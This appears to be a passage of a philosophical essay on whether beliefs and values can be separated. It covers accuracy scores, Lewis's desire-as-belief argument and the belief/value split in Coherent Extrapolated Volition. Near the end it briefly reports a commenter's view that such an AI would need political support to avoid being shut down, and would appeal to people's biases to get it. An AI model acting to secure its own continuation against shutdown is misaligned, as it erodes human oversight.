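The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, gives a true proposition the value 1 and a false one 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and a person's degrees of belief. Suppose an engineer's degree of belief is 0.3 that a start-up will succeed and 0.8 that it will fail.

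| Belief in success and in failure | Inaccuracy if it succeeds | Inaccuracy if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The second pair obeys the laws of probability and is more accurate whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that, under any continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy, beliefs that break these laws are always less accurate than some alternative that obeys them. No alternative is more accurate in every case than beliefs that obey the laws. A measure is strictly proper if anyone whose beliefs obey the laws expects those beliefs to be more accurate than any others.

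The result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the plain differences instead of their squares, both rows of the table score 1.5 if the start-up succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of Joyce's axioms for measuring accuracy are implausible and that Joyce's argument fails without them. But plain differences are also a flawed measure, because someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 would expect to be most accurate by being certain of it. Her expected inaccuracy would fall from 0.42 to 0.3.

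Another objection brings back state-dependent utility. Ben Levinstein points out that the importance of being accurate can depend on which world we are in. For example, facts about a stranger's wellbeing matter more to you in worlds where you fall in love with her. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will meet her, and accuracy about this matters three times as much if you do. The degree of belief with the lowest expected penalty is then

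(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

This is the formula for a risk-neutral probability, with the importance of accuracy in place of the value of a dollar. Joyce's argument therefore has to assume that accuracy is equally important in every state, much as Savage had to assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. But the argument still doesn't depend on what the engineer wants from her career, because the value involved is that of accuracy.

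Even if Joyce and Jaynes are right, they show only that we can justify rules for belief without mentioning desire. That doesn't make desire a kind of belief, and an agent with accurate beliefs and no desires would have no reason to choose anything.

### Goals as rigid beliefs

Following active inference, Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 that a goal is a belief so rigid that acting to make it true is easier than revising it.

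A robot might expect a handshake 10 cm above where its partner is holding out a hand. One setting determines how much of this gap the robot closes by revising its expectation and how much by lifting the partner's hand. If it revises the expectation by 9 cm and lifts the hand by 1 cm, the expectation works mostly like a belief. If it revises by 1 cm and lifts the hand by 9 cm, the same expectation works mostly like a desire, though there is no sharp boundary between the two.

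Ngo thinks this approach can explain how agents come to have beliefs and goals, whereas expected utility theory takes both as given. He also points out that people express their beliefs and goals using the same concepts, so changing a concept can change both. If someone wants to protect fish and then learns that whales aren't fish, she may have to reconsider what she wants as well as what she believes.

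But rigidity alone doesn't make a belief a goal. A man who is convinced that his business will fail, whatever the evidence, needn't try to ruin it. A mathematician will not give up her belief that 7 is prime, but she does nothing to make it true. Goals can also be flexible. Someone who wants tea may switch to coffee when offered it. The robot's expectation works like a desire because its designers connected the gap between expectation and observation to its motors. Without that connection, the robot would keep its false expectation and do nothing to make it true.

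Ngo treats forecasts and values differently in his own sketch of a mind. He imagines it as a coalition of smaller agents that use a prediction market to make forecasts, an auction to choose plans and a vote to settle values. An agent that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but one that wants it to happen has to coordinate every part. Forecasts can also be checked against events, while Ngo thinks nothing comparable exists for values. These are good reasons to treat the two differently, and they suggest that much of the difference between goals and beliefs remains even if we call goals beliefs.

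### Exchanging the agent and its environment

In the discussion of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Nesov suggests that beliefs concern what the environment could do and values concern what the agent should do. In a decision tree, beliefs apply to the branches that others choose, and values to the branches the agent chooses. If two agents swap places, "my values become your beliefs, and my beliefs become your values".

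The engineer joins whenever her probability of success is above 1/9, because joining is then worth more than the job. This threshold follows from what she wants, but an investor who wonders whether she will join has to predict it. Likewise, the investor decides when to commit, and she has to form beliefs about when he will. Whether something counts as a belief or a value may therefore depend on whose decision we are considering, in which case neither would be more fundamental.

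But the investor only needs to know the engineer's policy, which depends on her beliefs as well as her values. He could predict her choice equally well by thinking of her as the optimist. So the exchange turns one agent's policy into part of another's beliefs, without showing how that policy divides into beliefs and values. It also doesn't apply easily to the engineer's beliefs about the weather, since nobody chooses the weather.

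### Starting from events

Demski thinks we shouldn't start with a utility function over complete worlds. The view he rejects takes the possible worlds from physics, and then has to define people, beauty and everything else the agent cares about in terms of particles. He prefers to start with the agent's expectations about events it can think about, as Jeffrey's theory allows. The agent then doesn't need to know the value of any complete world. Its probabilities and desirabilities have to be consistent with each other, but neither is more fundamental.

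For example, suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. No finite record of days without a push shows that it will never push the button, so a program that examines the history one day at a time can't always calculate the utility. The agent can still have an expected utility. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to first pushing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pushing it. Its expected utility is then 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to −3.3. After three days without a push, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is −7.8. Since pushing the button now is worth 10, the agent should push it.

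Vanessa Kosoy replies that the example works because Demski chose convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random and pushes the button on the day it halts, if it ever does. We can calculate the probability of any finite record, but no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy the probability that the button is ever pushed. With utilities like this, there may also be no best policy, for example if waiting one more day is always slightly better but waiting forever is terrible.

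Kosoy agrees that an agent shouldn't have to define its values in terms of fundamental physics, but thinks it can avoid this and still have a utility function. The function could be defined over people, for example, while the agent learns physics as a more detailed model of how people and their surroundings behave. Demski answers that he wants to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out any that humans have. He adds that an agent without a best policy could aim to limit its losses. Kosoy's criticism weakens the case for abandoning utility functions, but both accounts allow an agent to have values before it knows what the world is made of.

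Two people who discussed Demski's proposal described their own decisions differently. One considers how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, then combines the two. The other, choosing between a video game, work and the piano, felt no such separation. When an option became more or less attractive, it felt like learning what would happen, for example that a friend would be bored by the game. These reports are a reason not to treat the separation as obvious from experience, though they don't show how either person's brain works.

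### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of direction of fit in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

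This distinction concerns norms of correctness, because it is about what ought to change when there is a mismatch. Michael Smith later gave a version based on internal mechanism and behaviour. In his account, a belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire for it to be true tends to persist and lead the person to make it true. The two versions can classify the same state differently. For example, wishful thinking persists despite contrary evidence, as a desire would, but is mistaken in the way a belief is.

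The difference between the norms matters in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone can read your mind and controls whether X is true. If your degree of belief is 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, he will make X true, and your inaccuracy will be only 0.05. If you believe anything else, he will make your beliefs inaccurate. Degrees of belief of 0.85 and 0.15 would obey the laws of probability and be more accurate than 0.8 and 0.1 whether X is true or false, but he would respond to them by making X false.

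If we choose beliefs as we choose actions, we should adopt 0.8 and 0.1, and Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept this. Jason Konek and Levinstein reject it because they think a belief should fit the world, and we shouldn't credit it for making the world fit it. They keep the laws of probability as a norm for belief in this case, but only by assuming this difference between belief and action.

### Can a desire be incorrect?

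Williams (2023), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, argues that many desires have a standard of correctness similar to truth. Someone may want a painful massage only because she thinks it will improve her posture. If it won't, her desire is misplaced. Williams measures the error in her desires by adding up the squared differences between how much she wants each thing and its "actual value", which is how good the world would be, by her own standards, if it happened. The Brier score measures the error in beliefs the same way.

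Suppose one ticket is worth 9 to the engineer if the start-up succeeds and nothing if it fails, and a second ticket is worth 9 if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. If she desires each with strength 6, her total squared error is 3² + 6² = 45 in either state. If she desired each with strength 4.5, the error would be 40.5 in either state. Williams proves that unless an agent's desires match the expected utilities of causal decision theory for some set of probabilities, some alternative desires have less error in every state. To conclude that these probabilities are her beliefs, he also assumes that whatever plays their role in her practical reasoning counts as what she believes.

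This narrows the gap between beliefs and desires, but only for instrumental desires, which depend on what something would bring about. Those desires are judged by what the person cares about for its own sake. Williams notes that a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, could use the same method to criticise basic desires. But that criticism assumes hedonism, and the mathematics gives no reason to accept hedonism.

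Beliefs and desires also still differ in their units. If we multiply all the engineer's utilities by 10, the error in her desires goes up by a factor of 100, while the error in her beliefs stays the same. We therefore can't add the two errors to decide which of two people has the better combination of beliefs and desires unless something fixes a common scale.

### Evidence, new tasks and communication

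It can be hard to tell whether an experience has changed an agent's beliefs or its values. Commenters on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* discuss a dog that stops barking after someone pokes it with a hot poker. One says that the dog now values barking less. Another says that it still wants to avoid pain and has learned that barking leads to pain. A third suggests that the connections that trigger barking have weakened, in which case the question of whether beliefs or values changed may have no answer. All three explanations fit the dog's silence, so the commenters disagree about the mechanism behind it.

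Experiments can separate some of these possibilities. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats pressed the lever less afterwards, in a test where it produced no pellets. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. But Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever. This suggests the same kind of animal can keep knowledge and value separate at one stage and act from habit at another.

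Transfer to new tasks is a similar sign of separation. A courier who knows a map can find her way to a new destination, which she couldn't do if she knew only "left, right, right". Suppose the engineer comes to value success at 12 instead of 9 but learns nothing about the market. In the original description, one utility changes and her beliefs stay the same. In the description that swaps Nesov's two measures, her probability of success if she joins rises from 0.53 to 0.59, although she has no new evidence. A quantity inside her that guides her choices and stays fixed when her tastes change would be a better candidate for her belief. But this wouldn't rule out the optimist, whose probability of success stays at 0.9 while the utility of success rises from 1 to 1.33.

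Communication does give a reason to prefer accurate probabilities to the optimist's. Suppose the engineer's friend values success at 5 and the job at 1, and the true chance of success is 0.1. If the engineer tells him 0.1, he values joining at 0.5 and takes the job. If she tells him the optimist's 0.9, he values joining at 4.5 and mistakenly joins. Accurate probabilities are useful to people who want different things, whereas the optimist's lead to good decisions only when combined with her own unusual utilities. We can see this difference in behaviour only by observing more than one person.

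Dai suggests that evolution may have favoured common priors because they make it easier to share information. If two people begin with the same probabilities, and one has more information and the other trusts her, she can report just her conclusions instead of all her evidence. It would therefore help if people differed mainly in their utilities. This hypothesis concerns how human minds came to be organised, and it gives a solitary agent no reason to separate beliefs from values in the same way. Dai also raises the possibility that the whole division is an accident of human evolution, without claiming that this is likely.

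His other suggestion is that using probabilities and utilities saves computation. An agent that represents its preferences with two probability functions has to update both when it learns something. An agent with a probability function and a utility function over complete outcomes has to update only the first, which halves the work. For example, when the investor commits, the engineer's probabilities change but her utilities of 9, 0 and 1 don't. This is a reason for a mechanism to use probabilities and utilities, but not a reason to use the engineer's rather than the optimist's, which save just as much computation.

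A commenter on Dai's post offers a more modest explanation. People can describe their probabilities well enough to give them to a calculating tool, so they call those beliefs. They use their own judgment for the rest of their preferences, and call those values. If so, the boundary depends partly on what we know how to write down, and it could move as we learn to describe more of what we want.

### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

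The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988, and more simply in 1996, that desires can't be beliefs about what is good. Suppose that how much someone desires A always equals her probability that A would be good. For simplicity, things are either good or not, and desires run from 0 to 1. If we call the proposition that A would be good G, then

V(A) = P(G)

In Jeffrey's theory, learning A doesn't change how desirable A is, because V(A) is already the expected utility of the world given that A is true. So if V(A) always equals P(G), learning A can't change P(G) either, which means A and G must be independent. They must also stay independent whatever else the person learns.

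An agent's desire for something can't always equal her probability that it would be good. Suppose A is that a charity gets a grant, and G is that this would be good. She gives A a probability of 0.5 and G a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent, so her probability that both are true is 0.3. She then learns that at least one of them is true, which had a probability of 0.8, and her probability for G rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If she also learns that the charity got the grant, her probability for G falls back to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Her desire for the grant would then have to fall from 0.75 to 0.6, although learning A isn't supposed to change it.

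Huw Price replied in 1989 that desire should match a conditional belief, so that V(A) = P(G given A). In the example this probability is 0.6 throughout, and the contradiction disappears. But we can make any bounded utilities satisfy this equation by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and inventing a proposition G whose probability in each outcome equals the outcome's utility. G need not have anything to do with goodness.

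Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argued in 1997 that Lewis's key step fails in causal decision theory. In Broome's prisoner's dilemma with a twin, you first think your twin is equally likely to act nicely or nastily. Counting only what your own act would cause, acting nicely is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If you learn that you will act nicely, you become 90% sure that your twin will too, and the value rises to 4.5. Williams reports a related result by Andrew Bacon, who showed that Jeffrey's desirabilities can't be the expectation of any actual value that is independent of the agent's beliefs. In the causal theory that Williams defends, desire is an expectation of this kind, but the actual values still depend on what the agent cares about.

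In 2004, Hájek and Philip Pettit suggested another reply to Lewis: which proposition "A would be good" expresses depends on the person's beliefs. G can then change when she learns something, so Lewis can't compare the probability of a single proposition before and after. This is consistent, but it gives up the idea that she is gradually discovering a fixed fact about goodness.

Lewis's argument is therefore strong against the simplest version of the view that desire is belief, in which desire in Jeffrey's sense is belief in a fixed proposition about the good. It doesn't rule out every connection between desires and beliefs about value, and it doesn't apply to Ngo's proposal, which identifies goals with predictions about what will happen instead of beliefs about what would be good.

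### Correcting beliefs while respecting values

Dai illustrates why the division matters with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want. The AI would do this partly by correcting people's false beliefs, while treating their values with much more respect. This requires distinguishing people's beliefs from their values.

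Suppose the AI has good reason to think that the start-up's chance of success is 0.3. If it replaces the engineer's 0.1 with 0.3, joining is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to her, so the AI concludes that she would want to join. If it describes her as the optimist and replaces 0.9 with 0.3, joining is worth only 0.3 and the job is worth 0.3 × 1/9 + 0.7 × 9, or about 6.3, so it concludes that she would want the job. The AI reaches opposite conclusions even though both descriptions matched her original choice and it corrected the probability to 0.3 in both.

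The conflict disappears if the AI gives her evidence instead of replacing her probabilities. Evidence that raises the original engineer's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the optimist's from 0.9 to about 0.97. Joining is then worth 2.7 times as much as the job in both descriptions, so she would join under either one. The descriptions also agree if the AI knows for certain whether the start-up would succeed and tells her. But real people often misinterpret evidence. To work out what they would conclude if they reasoned well, the AI would again have to identify their beliefs and decide which of their reactions were errors.

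Outright beliefs, as opposed to degrees of confidence, cause a further problem because they can depend on values even when the evidence is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account in which a person should believe something when the expected benefit of being right exceeds the expected harm of being wrong. Suppose two people both give a claim a probability of 0.65. The first assigns a value of 2 to a true belief and −3 to a false one, so believing the claim has an expected value of 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25, and she believes it. The second assigns values of 1 and −2, which gives −0.05, and suspends judgment. If the AI treated their disagreement as a factual error, it would override a difference in how they weigh being right against being wrong.

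Some values also depend on beliefs for their meaning. Suppose a woman wants to honour the spirits of her ancestors, and the AI is sure there are no spirits. Once it corrects her belief, it could conclude that she has nothing left to honour, or that she really wants to keep her ancestors' memory alive. Her old preferences may not determine which conclusion is right, because she never had to distinguish honouring the spirits from keeping the memory alive.

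In the discussion of Dai's post, Nesov says the choice of representation isn't very interesting because it doesn't change behaviour. Dai replies that the choice matters for Yudkowsky's proposal, and that if it shouldn't matter, this seems to be an argument against the proposal. Another commenter accepts that conclusion and adds that such an AI would need enough political support to avoid being shut down, so it would have to appeal to people whose biases blur the distinction.

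Dai's reply is right about any procedure that edits beliefs directly, because such a procedure can't rely on behaviour alone. Direction of fit determines only how to treat a belief once the procedure has found one. To find beliefs, it needs evidence about how people's minds work, such as which attitudes change when people learn something and which change when their tastes do. Where that evidence doesn't separate beliefs from values, as with the woman and her ancestors, the designers have to decide what to count as her values, and they could ask her.
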